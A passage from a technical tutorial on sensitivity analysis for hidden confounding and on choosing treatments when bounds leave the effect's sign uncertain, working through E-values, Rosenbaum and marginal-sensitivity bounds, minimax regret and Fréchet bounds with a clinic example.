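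In the running example's sample of 1,000, an analyst could pair each of the 400 takers with a non-taker at random, since the data contain no other characteristics. We would expect only the taker to recover in 35% of pairs (0.7 × 0.5) and only the non-taker to recover in 15% (0.3 × 0.5), or 140 pairs and 60 pairs. If the treatment changed nobody's outcome, the one person who recovered in each of these 200 pairs would have recovered regardless. Without hidden bias, that person would be the taker in about 100 pairs, and 140 would be very unlikely. If Γ is 1.8, that person could be the taker in about 129 pairs on average, and chance could then plausibly produce 140. With unlimited data, hidden bias could explain the whole result only once Γ/(1 + Γ) reached 0.7, which happens when Γ is 7/3, or about 2.33.

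Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 marginal sensitivity model compares each person's odds of treatment with the overall odds among people with the same recorded characteristics, instead of with a partner's odds. Its parameter Λ (lambda) is the largest factor by which the hidden cause can raise or lower a person's odds from that overall figure. In the running example, the overall odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If Λ is 1.5, everyone's odds must lie between 0.44 and 1.

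This limits the missing averages a and b. By Bayes's rule, the odds of treatment among people who would recover if treated, divided by the average odds, equal 0.70/b. Among people who would stay ill if treated, the same ratio is 0.30/(1 − b). Both ratios must lie between 1/Λ and Λ. The calculation for Λ = 1.5 follows.

1. The condition on people who would recover with treatment puts b at 47% or more.
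2. The condition on people who would stay ill with treatment puts 1 − b between 20% and 45%, so b is between 55% and 80%. This is the stricter of the two conditions.
3. Among non-takers, 50% recovered and 50% did not. The same reasoning puts a between 33% and 67%.
4. The average treatment effect is 0.6b − 0.4a − 0.02. Its lowest value is 0.33 − 0.267 − 0.02 = 0.04 and its highest is 0.48 − 0.133 − 0.02 = 0.33.

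These bounds are sharp because they use both the condition on people who would recover and the condition on people who would not. An analyst who applied only the first would get a lower limit of −4 points and wrongly conclude that the sign was in doubt.

| Limit Λ | a: takers, had they gone without | b: non-takers, had they taken it | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
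| 1.5 | 33 to 67% | 55 to 80% | +4 to +33 |
| 5/3 | 30 to 70% | 50 to 82% | 0 to +35 |
| 2 | 25 to 75% | 40 to 85% | −8 to +39 |
| 3 | 17 to 83% | 23 to 90% | −21 to +45 |

The breakdown value is the limit Λ at which the interval first touches zero. For Λ between 1.5 and 2, the lowest possible b is 1 − 0.3Λ and the highest possible a is 1 − 0.5/Λ. Putting these into the formula for the effect and setting it to zero gives 0.18 − 0.18Λ + 0.2/Λ = 0, so Λ = 5/3. At that point a is 70% and b is 50%, as in the world from the first section where the treatment does nothing.

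Rosenbaum's 7/3 describes the same scenario. People who would recover anyway have odds of treatment of 28 to 30, or 0.93, and the rest have odds of 12 to 30, or 0.40. The average is 0.67. The larger departure from that average is a factor of 5/3, while the two groups differ from each other by a factor of 7/3. Someone who didn't know this might think the larger number meant that the result was more robust under Rosenbaum's method.

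Severity shifts the odds of treatment by much more than the breakdown value of 5/3. Mildly ill people have treatment odds of 2, three times the average, so the limit would have to be 3 to allow for severity. Severity has to be that strong to change the answer because it predicts recovery only roughly, whereas the breakdown value assumes a hidden cause that predicts recovery perfectly. A real hidden cause with a strength somewhat above 5/3 might therefore not change the conclusion.

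### Shares of variance

Many studies estimate effects by linear regression, where risk ratios and odds are awkward. For these, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed the robustness value in 2020. It is the share of the variation in both treatment and outcome, after accounting for the recorded characteristics, that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. If R² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the treatment accounts for, and f² = R²/(1 − R²), then

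robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the running example, treatment accounts for 3.9% of the variation in recovery, so f² is 0.041 and the robustness value is about 18%. Severity explains 24% of the variation in treatment and 13% of the remaining variation in recovery, which is enough to remove the whole effect. As with the E-value, a hidden cause with a weaker link to either treatment or recovery can still remove the effect if its link to the other is strong enough.

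*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes a more direct measure called the G-value. This is the smallest total bias that would undo a finding, and it equals the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. In the sample of 1,000, where the raw difference is 20 points with a margin of error of 6, the G-value is 14 points.

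| Method | What it limits | Value at which the effect could be zero, given unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Cornfield's inequality | How many times commoner the hidden cause is among takers | 1.4 |
| E-value | The same, and the factor by which the hidden cause changes the chance of recovery | 2.15 if both are equal |
| Rosenbaum's bounds | The ratio of two matched people's odds of treatment | 2.33 |
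| Marginal sensitivity model | The ratio of a person's odds of treatment to the average | 1.67 |
| Robustness value | The share of remaining variation explained in both treatment and outcome | 18% |

### Comparing hidden causes with measured ones

A breakdown value of 5/3 is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how strong hidden causes tend to be. Analysts often judge this by benchmarking, which means measuring the strength of a recorded characteristic and using it for comparison.

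Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, give an example with data on 1,461 Americans. People with low incomes in 1971 were 1.27 times as likely to have died by 1992, after adjustment for age, sex, race, education and physical activity. The E-value was 1.86, and the robustness value for a related regression estimate was 7.6%. They calculated that the association would remain even with a hidden cause three times as strong as sex.

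That is reassuring only if the hidden causes of poverty and early death are about as strong as sex. Childhood illness, for instance, might be much stronger. The conclusion can depend heavily on which recorded variable is used for comparison. If the clinic in the running example had recorded only sex, and men's odds of treatment were 1.1 times the average, a breakdown value of 5/3 would look comfortable even though severity, at 3 on the same scale, was missing from the data.

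A yardstick's measured strength also depends on what else is in the analysis, as VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) acknowledge in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, and it can vary between populations. A more technical problem arises because regression compares people who had the same treatment. Suppose age is the yardstick, severity of illness is the hidden cause, and older people and mildly ill people are both more likely to take the treatment. Among those who take it, the young will then tend to be mildly ill, since something other than age must have led them to treatment. Age and severity become linked within this group even if they are unrelated in the population, so the apparent effect of age on recovery includes part of the effect of severity. Cinelli and Hazlett offer a formal comparison that corrects for this, on the further assumption that the hidden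 cause is unrelated to the recorded ones.

### The dispute over routine E-values

The E-value takes one line to calculate. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) repeats an earlier proposal that researchers report the E-value whenever they are interested in causal effects.

John Ioannidis and two colleagues objected, in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, that the E-value rises almost in a straight line with the effect estimate and so adds no information. The formula supports this, since its only input is the risk ratio, and above a ratio of about 2 the result is about 0.5 less than twice the ratio. It doesn't account for how common the hidden cause is or whether anyone has a plausible candidate. The E-value also depends on how the analyst labels the outcome. In the running example,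 the same data give 2.15 for recovering and 2.72 for staying ill.

Critics disagree about whether E-values make people too confident in a finding or too doubtful of it. According to Sjölander and Greenland, Ioannidis's group worried about false comfort, because dozens of modest hidden causes could add up to a very strong one. Another group thought that E-values for unsuspected confounders encouraged "unwarranted paranoia", since epidemiology has few cases in which such a confounder completely refuted a plausible finding.

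Sjölander and Greenland ran a simulation to show that both worries can be justified. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether anti-inflammatory painkillers were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated the estimate adjusted for all 14 recorded characteristics, a risk ratio of 1.15, as the truth, and then hid characteristics from the analysis. With all 14 hidden, the ratio was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the combined strengths of the hidden characteristics were at least 9.93 for treatment and 261 for the outcome, large enough to allow a true ratio as low as 0.13. These strengths were so large because each is a maximum over every combination of the 14 characteristics, including combinations that hardly anyone has. The true strengths can therefore far exceed an impressive E-value while adding little bias. With nothing hidden,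 the E-value was 1.57, which might make the result look fragile, although by construction no bias remained.

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported a total of 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. VanderWeele and Mathur, replying in defense of E-values, noted from the same review that only 34 papers named a specific confounder they had failed to account for, and that 33 reported an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. Omitting the E-value for the interval makes a result look more robust. In the running example's sample of 1,000, the lower confidence limit of the risk ratio is about 1.26, which has an E-value of 1.84, compared with 2.15 for the estimate.

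VanderWeele and Mathur accept that researchers misuse E-values and probably report them more often when they are large. But they note that of 69 comparison papers from the same journals that did not report E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They recommend that researchers name likely confounders, report the E-value for the confidence interval and compare it with the strength of known causes. They also concede that if a study leaves out several important known confounders, even a large E-value provides little evidence, and researchers should look for other data. With these conditions, the defenders' position is not far from the critics'. They still disagree about whether researchers who can calculate an E-value in seconds will go on to examine specific confounders or will report the number instead.

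Two recent medical papers interpret similar E-values differently. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* reports an E-value of 2.12 for a type of stomach medicine, or 1.16 at the confidence limit, and concludes that its E-values together support the robustness of the findings. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* also reports about 1.16 at the confidence limit, but calls that robustness "only modest" and warns readers not to treat the E-value as evidence of causality. The second interpretation is better because a hidden cause that made both the treatment and the outcome about a sixth more likely could be enough to make either result statistically inconclusive.

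E-values are more useful when the reader has a specific hidden cause in mind. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents* (Kyule, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) covers about 14,000 adolescents in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those exposed to other people's smoke, 4.4% used tobacco or nicotine, against 2.4% of the rest. Having friends or parents who smoke could easily cause both, but the researchers lacked that information for part of the sample, so they left it out of the main model and used E-values to assess its possible influence. The raw ratio of 1.8 corresponds to an E-value of about 3.1, which means smoking friends could explain the whole difference if they were about three times as common among exposed adolescents and tripled the chance of using tobacco or nicotine. Neither condition seems far-fetched, and data from the adolescents who did answer questions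 about friends and family could provide a rough estimate of each.

### Where the limit comes from

Every row of the table for the marginal sensitivity model fits the running example's data equally well, so the data cannot show whether the true limit is 1, 1.5 or 3. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* calls the strengths that an analyst must supply "guesses". In *The history of confounding*, Vandenbroucke describes reasoning about confounding as almost entirely "a priori", something that researchers impose on the data.

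Some guesses are better supported than others. A doctor at the clinic may know that mildly ill patients are the ones who ask for the treatment. If another clinic recorded severity and its patients behave similarly, its figures could replace the guess. An AI system could also list possible hidden causes that the analyst overlooked. Without such evidence, an advisor who chooses a limit of 1.5 will tell patients that the treatment helps on average, and one who chooses 2 will tell them that it might do harm.

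## Choosing when the bounds do not settle which option is better

A patient who hears that a treatment might raise the average recovery rate by as much as 39 points or lower it by as much as 8 still has to accept or decline it, and a clinic still has to decide whom to treat. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has several rules for such cases, and they can lead to opposite choices from the same bounds.

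### What each criterion recommends

Suppose a clinic must set a policy for a new population just like the one in the running example, and knows only the no-assumption bounds. Recovery would be between 28% and 88% if everyone took the treatment, and between 30% and 70% if no one did. Each pair of values for a and b is a possible state of the world, s. Let w(c, s) be the share of people who recover if the clinic takes action c in state s.

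One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nobody has a reason to choose an action that another dominates. Here dominance rules out nothing, because treating everyone is better wherever the average effect is positive and worse wherever it is negative. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out three criteria that go further:

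- Subjective expected welfare: choose the action with the largest Σ π(s) w(c, s), where π(s) is the decision maker's own probability for state s.
- Maximin: choose the action with the largest minₛ w(c, s), which is its worst possible result.
- Minimax regret: choose the action with the smallest maxₛ [max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s)]. The part in brackets is the regret, the gap between the best available action d in that state and the action taken.

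| Action | Worst possible recovery | Mean recovery if all values of a and b are equally likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 28% | 58% | 42 points |
| Treat no one | 30% | 50% | 58 points |
| Treat a random 58% | 28.8% | 54.6% | 24 points |

If the clinic thinks all values of a and b are equally likely, each averages 50%. The mean effect, 0.6b − 0.4a − 0.02, is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the clinic should treat everyone. This result depends only on the two averages. Another clinic might suspect that mildly ill people seek out the treatment, and so expect about 60% of takers to recover without it (a) and only about 40% of non-takers to recover with it (b). Its mean effect would be 0.24 − 0.24 − 0.02 = −0.02, and it should treat no one.

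Maximin favours treating no one. In the worst case every hidden outcome is a failure, so maximin compares only the recorded recoveries. Of the whole population, 30% recovered without the treatment and 28% recovered with it. That margin has little to do with whether the treatment works, because it depends on how many people took it. If 42% of people had taken the treatment instead of 40%, with the same recovery rates, 29.0% of the population would have recovered without it and 29.4% with it, and maximin would have favoured treating everyone.

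Minimax regret counts both the gains the clinic might forgo and the losses it might incur. Treating no one could forgo a gain of 58 points, and treating everyone could cause a loss of 42. Treating a random 58% of people limits the regret to 24 points wherever the true effect falls within the bounds.

### Splitting a population

The 58% comes from a short derivation. Suppose the average effect lies somewhere between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive, and the clinic treats a random share z of the population. If the treatment helps, the clinic regrets not treating the rest, by at most (1 − z)U. If it harms, the clinic regrets treating the share it did, by at most −zL. Raising z shrinks the one and enlarges the other, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

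(1 − z)U = −zL, which gives z = U/(U − L)

The largest regret at that share is −LU/(U − L). In the running example U − L is 1, so z is 0.58 and the largest regret is 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.24. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same formula for any choice between two actions, and notes that minimax regret always splits or randomises between them when the better one is unknown.

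The share depends only on the two ends of the interval and is not the probability that the treatment works. The randomised invitation described earlier narrowed the bounds to −18 and +42 points, which raised the share to 42/60, or 70%, and reduced the largest regret to 12.6 points. If the whole interval is above zero, everyone should get the treatment.

If the clinic has to treat everyone alike, minimax regret favours treatment when the midpoint between L and U is positive. Dominitz and Manski apply this to a doctor choosing between watching a patient and operating. If full health counts as 1, untreated illness counts as 0, and surgery always removes the disease but has side effects that lower welfare to 0.8, then surgery is better when the chance of illness is above 20%. If the doctor knows only that the chance is between 5% and 30%, the midpoint is 17.5%, so minimax regret favours watching.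 Maximin favours surgery, because the worst case for watching is 0.7, below the 0.8 from surgery.

### Choosing a rule before seeing the data

So far we have assumed that the clinic knows the recorded shares exactly. In practice it has only a sample, and it can ask in advance which rule for turning samples into decisions is best. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies this question for estimates that follow a normal distribution with a known spread. In its framework, a rule gives a share of patients to treat, from 0 to 1, for every possible data set. The paper finds that each of the standard criteria for choosing a rule has problems.

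Dominance rules out nothing at all here. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and in this setting every rule is admissible, including one that adopts a policy only when the estimated benefit is extremely negative. The theorem requires that, over some range of true averages for the data, the effect could have either sign. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose some rule dominated another. Take any true average at which the effect could be positive or negative.
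2. If the supposedly better rule treats more people on average there, it does worse when the effect is negative. If it treats fewer, it does worse when the effect is positive. So both rules must treat the same share on average.
3. This holds at every true average in the range. For normally distributed data, two rules whose averages agree throughout such a range must be the same rule, so neither dominates.

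The last step fails for some other kinds of data. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example in which the measurement error never exceeds 1 and the true effect is always within 1 of the measured quantity. An estimate above 2 then means that the effect must be positive, so always tossing a coin is worse than tossing it only when the estimate is between −2 and 2. The theorem also depends on partial identification. When data can reveal the effect, a 1956 result rules out every rule except those that treat everyone once the estimate passes some threshold.

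Maximin has a different problem, which is that it can make the data irrelevant. The theorem assumes that in some possible states of the world the new policy is no better than the status quo, and that the status quo can turn out as badly in those states as in any others. Never adopting the policy is then a maximin rule, whatever the data show, because no rule can guarantee more than the status quo yields in the worst of those states, and keeping the status quo guarantees that much. In the running example the maximin choice did depend on the data, but only because the clinic treated the recorded shares as settled. A clinic choosing its rule before seeing the data would have to consider a world in which nobody recovers under either option, so no rule could guarantee any recoveries.

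In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) find the same defect in a problem about evidence of unknown quality. Suppose a source reports which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and its reports are right somewhere between 50% and 100% of the time. Under maximin, the worst case is a worthless source, so the listener ignores it. Under minimax regret with squared error, a listener who hears one report should put 75% probability on what it says, halfway between the 50% appropriate for a worthless source and the 100% appropriate for a perfect one. If the source is informative, this cautious listener eventually learns the truth from repeated reports, but more slowly than someone who knew the source's quality.

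Minimax regret does use the data, but it may not select a single rule. This theorem needs more conditions: the possible states must be symmetric around zero, the effect and the data's averages must depend on the state linearly, and the bounds must be wide compared with the sampling error. The simplest case has one estimate with standard error σ, and a true effect within k of the estimate's true average μ. The reasoning in that case is:

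1. If μ is zero, the effect could be +k or −k and the data give no hint which. The best any rule can do is treat half the population on average, for a largest regret of k/2.
2. Consider the rule "treat everyone if the estimate is positive, otherwise no one". It treats half on average when μ is zero. If μ is slightly negative, the effect could still be as high as μ + k, but the rule now withholds treatment more often. Its largest regret there is (μ + k) × Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
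3. As μ falls below zero, the first factor shrinks and the second grows. The growth wins if k is more than √(π/2), or about 1.25, times σ. Regret then exceeds k/2, so the rule is not optimal.
4. A rule that responds more gradually avoids this by splitting the population when the estimate is near zero. Many gradual rules work, because they only have to keep regret at or below k/2 everywhere.

When k is smaller than 1.25σ, the simple threshold rule is optimal. When k is larger, infinitely many rules achieve minimax regret. Every such rule that treats more people as the estimate rises will, for some data, treat only part of the population.

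The running example fits this case if the analyst assumes that the recovery rates of takers and non-takers would differ by at most 25 points under each option. In the sample of 1,000, the estimate is 20 points with a standard error of about 3, and the effect lies between −5 and +45 points before allowing for sampling error. One minimax-regret rule, which raises the treated share linearly between two cut-offs, would treat 90% of people. Another, which follows a smooth curve and always treats some people but not all, would treat 84%. Both rules have the same worst-case regret over all the data that could have been observed.

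Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the straight-line rule because it splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates. The rule also gives a new kind of breakdown value, the amount of hidden bias at which treating everyone stops being the best choice. For an estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 3, the usual breakdown value is 3 points, but under the straight-line rule, treating everyone remains the best choice until the possible bias reaches about 4.4 points. With more precise estimates, the two values are almost the same.

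### Partial priors and squared regret

A decision maker may be willing to state probabilities for quantities that data can reveal but not for those that data can't. Robust Bayes methods allow this by working with a set of priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) uses one prior for the estimate's true average and allows every possible prior for the effect within its bounds. It then minimises the largest expected regret over that set.

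In the simplest case, suppose the true average is either +20 or −20 points, with equal probability, and the effect lies within 25 points of it. A decision maker who applies the criterion after seeing the data should treat 90% of people if the estimate is positive and 10% if it is negative. Someone who commits to a rule before seeing the data may have many optimal rules. If it is possible to treat only some people, the two approaches agree only when knowing the true average would reveal whether the effect is positive or negative.

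A Bayesian with a single prior never needs to randomise. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues explain why splitting after seeing the data can still make sense by imagining a game against an opponent who picks the worst prior. As in matching pennies, a player who always makes the same choice is easy to exploit.

Another approach changes how regret counts. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, average the square of regret over possible samples, which penalises rules that usually do well but occasionally do very badly. The optimal share to treat is then always strictly between 0 and 1:

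share = e^(2a\*t) / (e^(2a\*t) + 1)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a\* depends on the width of the bounds relative to that error. If the effect is point-identified, a\* is about 1.23, so an estimate one standard error above zero leads to treating 92% of people. As the bounds widen, a\* falls towards zero and the share of people treated falls towards one half.

Squaring regret also breaks some of the ties among minimax-regret rules. If the data are pure noise, a rule that treats everyone when the noise is positive has the same average regret as one that always treats half, but its regret varies more from sample to sample, so its mean square regret is higher. With unlimited data and known bounds, squaring does not change the best split, which is still 58% in the running example.

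### Rules that use a limit on hidden confounding

The marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far a hidden cause can shift anyone's odds of treatment, supplies narrower bounds for these criteria. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use it to learn policies that assign treatment according to recorded characteristics such as education or income. They study two versions of maximin:

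- Maximin welfare compares the worst possible outcome with treatment to the worst possible outcome without it.
- Maximin improvement compares the worst possible outcome with treatment to the best possible outcome without it, so it favours treatment only where a benefit is certain.

In the running example, if the limit Λ is 2, recovery would be at least 52% with everyone treated and at least 40% with no one treated, so maximin welfare favours treating everyone. But recovery with no one treated could be as high as 60%, so maximin improvement favours treating no one.

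| Limit Λ | Average effect | Maximin welfare | Maximin improvement | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +4 to +33 points | Treat everyone | Treat everyone | Treat everyone |
| 2 | −8 to +39 | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Treat 83% |
| 3 | −21 to +45 | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Treat 68% |
| No limit | −42 to +58 | Treat no one | Treat no one | Treat 58% |

An advisor using maximin improvement would stop recommending the treatment when Λ reaches the breakdown value of 5/3, while one using maximin welfare would recommend it until Λ reaches 11. Describing either advisor's recommendation only as "robust to the worst case" would leave out the choice of criterion that determined it.

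*Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) puts several such criteria into a common form. Each criterion replaces the unknown effect for each type of person with a value calculated from the bounds, then chooses the policy that would do best if those values were the true effects. The value is the lower bound on the effect for maximin improvement, and the midpoint of the bounds for minimax regret without splitting.

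Jin and colleagues tested their method on two American programmes. In a job-training study, the standard policy, which assumed no hidden confounding, would have trained nearly everyone. As the permitted confounding increased, the robust policies concentrated on people with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, the standard policy would have enrolled no children, whereas the robust policy gave priority to children whose families had low incomes and whose mothers had little education. A rule that enrolled children only if they were guaranteed to do better than with no programme would be very unlikely to add children whom the standard policy left out, so this result must be partly due to comparing worst cases. It would be misleading to call the robust policy more cautious, since it spends money where the standard policy would not.

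Most studies have no external benchmark for checking the limit, but the job-training study had one. Eligibility for training had been randomised, so they could use it as an instrument to get separate bounds. They chose the smallest Λ at which the sensitivity model's lower bound was no higher than the instrument's.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the clinic that treats 58% of people is not acting on a coherent opinion. Under any single prior, everyone should get the option with the higher expected recovery rate, and a split can be best only if the expected effect is exactly zero. A clinic that thinks all values of a and b are equally likely gives up 3.4 points of expected recovery by treating 58% of people instead of everyone.

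Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that data do not revise the part of the prior that concerns the effect once the identified quantities are given. The usual defence of priors, that their influence fades as data accumulate, therefore does not hold here. Even after ten million records, the mean effect of 8 points would still come entirely from the assumption that a and b average 50%. Dominitz and Manski argue that decision theory must therefore also serve people who cannot form credible probabilities.

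That reply works well against an invented prior but less well against an informed one. A doctor who has seen mildly ill patients ask for the treatment knows something about a and b, and a criterion that uses only the ends of the interval ignores that knowledge. The doctor could use it to narrow the bounds before applying the criterion, or to state a prior for part of the problem.

Bayesians also object to judging a rule by what it would have done with data that never appeared. Dominitz and Manski accept that such judgments are controversial when the decision maker can wait for the data, but consider them appropriate when someone has to commit in advance, as in the design of algorithms. A developer who sets how a program will respond to future studies has to commit in advance, unlike a doctor who already has the study.

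### How regret depends on the list of options

Regret compares an action with the best alternative, so adding an alternative can change the ranking of the others. To illustrate this, we can consider only the two most extreme worlds in the running example and add a second drug with invented recovery rates.

| Action | Recovery where the treatment does best | Recovery where the treatment does worst | Largest regret without the second drug | Largest regret with it |
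|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 88% | 28% | 42 points | 72 points |
| Treat no one | 30% | 70% | 58 points | 58 points |
| Give everyone the second drug | 10% | 100% | – | 78 points |

If the clinic cannot split the population, minimax regret at first favours treating everyone. Once the second drug is available, it favours treating no one, even though the clinic doesn't use the second drug. Adding an option can't reverse how expected welfare or maximin ranks the original two, because both rules score each option independently of the others.

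Dominitz and Manski answer that they aim to improve actual decisions and do not value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A clinic with a fixed set of options can reasonably accept this. The answer is less satisfying for an advisor who also draws up the options. Such an advisor could give two patients with the same illness different advice because one mentioned an extra drug.

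Leaving a good option off the list can affect the choice under every criterion. In the running example, the clinic could also let people keep choosing for themselves. If the new population chooses as the old one did, exactly 58% will recover, whereas treating no one guarantees only 30%. Maximin would now favour letting people choose. Under the uniform prior, letting people choose ties with treating everyone. Minimax regret would favour treating a random 30% and letting the other 70% choose, which lowers the largest regret from 24 points to 21. Jin and colleagues also extend their method to include self-selection, reasoning that people may know things about themselves that the records lack.

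### Different treatment for identical people

A clinic that treats a random 58% gives different care to people who are identical in every recorded respect. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms calling for "equal treatment of equals" often forbid this, and calculates how much such a rule increases the largest regret. In the running example, the increase is from 24 points to 42.

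Manski defends splitting as a form of diversification. Treating everyone risks a large error in one direction, and treating no one risks a large error in the other. A split makes some of both errors but limits the size of each, much as an investor avoids putting all their money into one company. Assigning treatment by lottery also gives everyone the same chance beforehand, although only some people are then treated. Whether that is equal enough is a moral question that cannot be settled by calculating regret.

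*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) offers another argument from fairness. Suppose a policy helps half of a population by 30 points and harms the other half by 10, and the rule cannot tell them apart. Treating everyone maximises average welfare but places all the regret on the half it harms. A planner who dislikes unequal regret would often prefer to treat only some people. For example, a planner who minimises average squared regret would treat 90%. This argument applies even when the planner knows the effects exactly.

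In 2009, Manski added that splitting patients between the options also produces information. If the clinic picks the 58% at random from 10,000 people, it has in effect run a trial with 5,800 treated and 4,200 untreated patients. The comparison would estimate the average effect to within about 2 points, and next year's patients could all get whichever option had done better. This is a strong reason to randomise when outcomes appear quickly and more patients will follow. It is a much weaker reason to choose 58%, because the clinic might learn nearly as much from a trial on a tenth of the population.

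This reasoning does not carry over easily to one patient making one choice. Tossing a weighted coin gives the same average regret as splitting a population between the two options, but after the toss the patient either takes the treatment and could be 58 points worse off in expectation, or goes without and could be 42 points worse off. A doctor or an AI system that advises thousands of similar patients is closer to the planner's position, although each patient may want advice that serves their own interests rather than advice that spreads risk across the group.

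Banning lotteries doesn't remove the problem. A rule could make treatment depend on an irrelevant detail of the data, such as the last digit of an estimate, and achieve nearly the same regret without explicit randomising. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unnatural and see little value in pursuing them.

### States left off the list

All these criteria start from a list of possible states, and a state missing from the list cannot affect the choice. Dominitz and Manski mention a study of American inflation policy that modelled the central bank as weighing three economic theories from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of these theories in 1959, so the study gave each of those two a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think the two theories belonged at the time to a residual state, which covers everything that nobody has yet described.

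Their proposal, from November 2026, has two parts. The first gives each state a degree of membership μ(s) from 0 to 1 instead of putting it on the list or leaving it off. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add to 1, so someone can raise one without lowering the others. Weighted minimax regret multiplies each option's regret in each state by that state's degree of membership, then picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

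In the running example, suppose the clinic gives full membership to effects between −8 and +39 points, the range for a limit of Λ = 2, and half membership to the rest of the no-assumption range. The largest weighted loss from treating everyone is then 21 points, because half of 42 is more than the 8 points at full weight. The largest weighted loss from treating no one is still 39 points, because half of 58 is 29. The share to treat is 39/(39 + 21), or 65%. This is between the 83% for a strict limit of 2 and the 58% for no limit, and the clinic no longer has to choose a sharp cut-off.

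Dominitz and Manski test each weighted criterion against three requirements. It should never rank an action above one that dominates it. States with zero membership should not affect its choice. If it selects the action that is best in some state, giving that state more weight should not make it select an action that is worse there. Weighted expected welfare and weighted minimax regret meet all three, but weighted expected welfare is the same as using an ordinary prior when the weights have a finite sum. Weighted maximin can fail the second and third. If all recovery rates are positive, a state with zero membership contributes a weighted recovery of zero. This is the worst case for every action, so all the actions tie.

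The other part of the proposal deals with the residual state, where nobody can say how well each action would do. A decision maker may still be willing to put bounds on the difference between two actions. Suppose the clinic must treat everyone or no one, and judges that a side effect nobody has thought of could make treatment worse by 0 to 90 points. Without the residual state, the largest regret is 42 points for treating everyone and 58 for treating no one. If the residual state has a membership of 0.5, the largest weighted regret for treating everyone rises to 45, which is still below 58, so treating everyone remains the better choice. If the membership is 0.7, that regret rises to 63 and the clinic should treat no one. Dominitz and Manski connect this to the precautionary principle, which favours safe options over those open to unpleasant surprises.

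The example also shows the proposal's main weakness, that the recommendation depends on a number with no obvious source. In Dominitz and Manski's version of weighted minimax regret, sample data do not change the degrees of membership. A Bayesian could fairly ask why someone who cannot state a credible probability should find it easier to state a credible degree of membership. Dominitz and Manski admit that a person may struggle to give one for the residual state, and they plan to find out by asking real decision makers.

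## Harm to individuals that even a perfect trial cannot reveal

Suppose the clinic in the running example runs an ideal trial, in which 70% of patients recover with the treatment and 50% recover without it. The average treatment effect is exactly 20 percentage points, so a clinic that only wants to maximize recoveries should treat everyone and no longer needs maximin or minimax regret. But the same results could mean that the treatment cures 20% of patients and harms nobody, or that it cures 50% and stops 30% from recovering.

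### The Fréchet bounds

Let r be the share of people who would recover with or without the treatment. The 70% who recover with the treatment consist of this group and the people it helps. The 50% who recover without it consist of this group and the people it harms. So:

- share helped = 0.70 − r
- share harmed = 0.50 − r
- share who would not recover either way = r − 0.20

None of these can be negative, so r lies between 20% and 50%. This puts the share helped between 20% and 50% and the share harmed between 0% and 30%. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. A larger trial would not narrow them, because it would still show only one potential outcome per patient.

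The share harmed cannot exceed either the share who would recover without the treatment or the share who would stay ill with it. If 99% recovered with the treatment and 79% without it, the average effect would again be 20 points, but the treatment could harm at most 1% of people. Dawid and Senn (2023) show in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the upper and lower bounds on the share harmed are equal only when everyone would have the same outcome under one of the options.

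### What people's own choices reveal

Records of people who chose for themselves can narrow the bounds. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity and sufficiency as the probability that a person would recover with the treatment and would not recover without it. Across a population, this is the share helped. Let R₁ be the recovery rate if everyone took the treatment, R₀ the rate if no one did, and R the rate when people choose. The sharp bounds, which date from 2000, are:

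- lower bound: the largest of 0, R₁ − R₀, R − R₀ and R₁ − R
- upper bound: the smallest of R₁, 1 − R₀, M, and R₁ − R₀ + (1 − M)

Here M is the share of people who either took the treatment and recovered or went without it and stayed ill. The share harmed equals the share helped minus the average effect, R₁ − R₀. The table combines the same trial with three invented sets of records. In each set, 40% of people take the treatment.

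| Records | Takers who recover | Non-takers who recover | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 70% | 50% | 20 to 50% | 0 to 30% |
| Many people choose what suits them | 90% | 70% | 28 to 50% | 8 to 30% |
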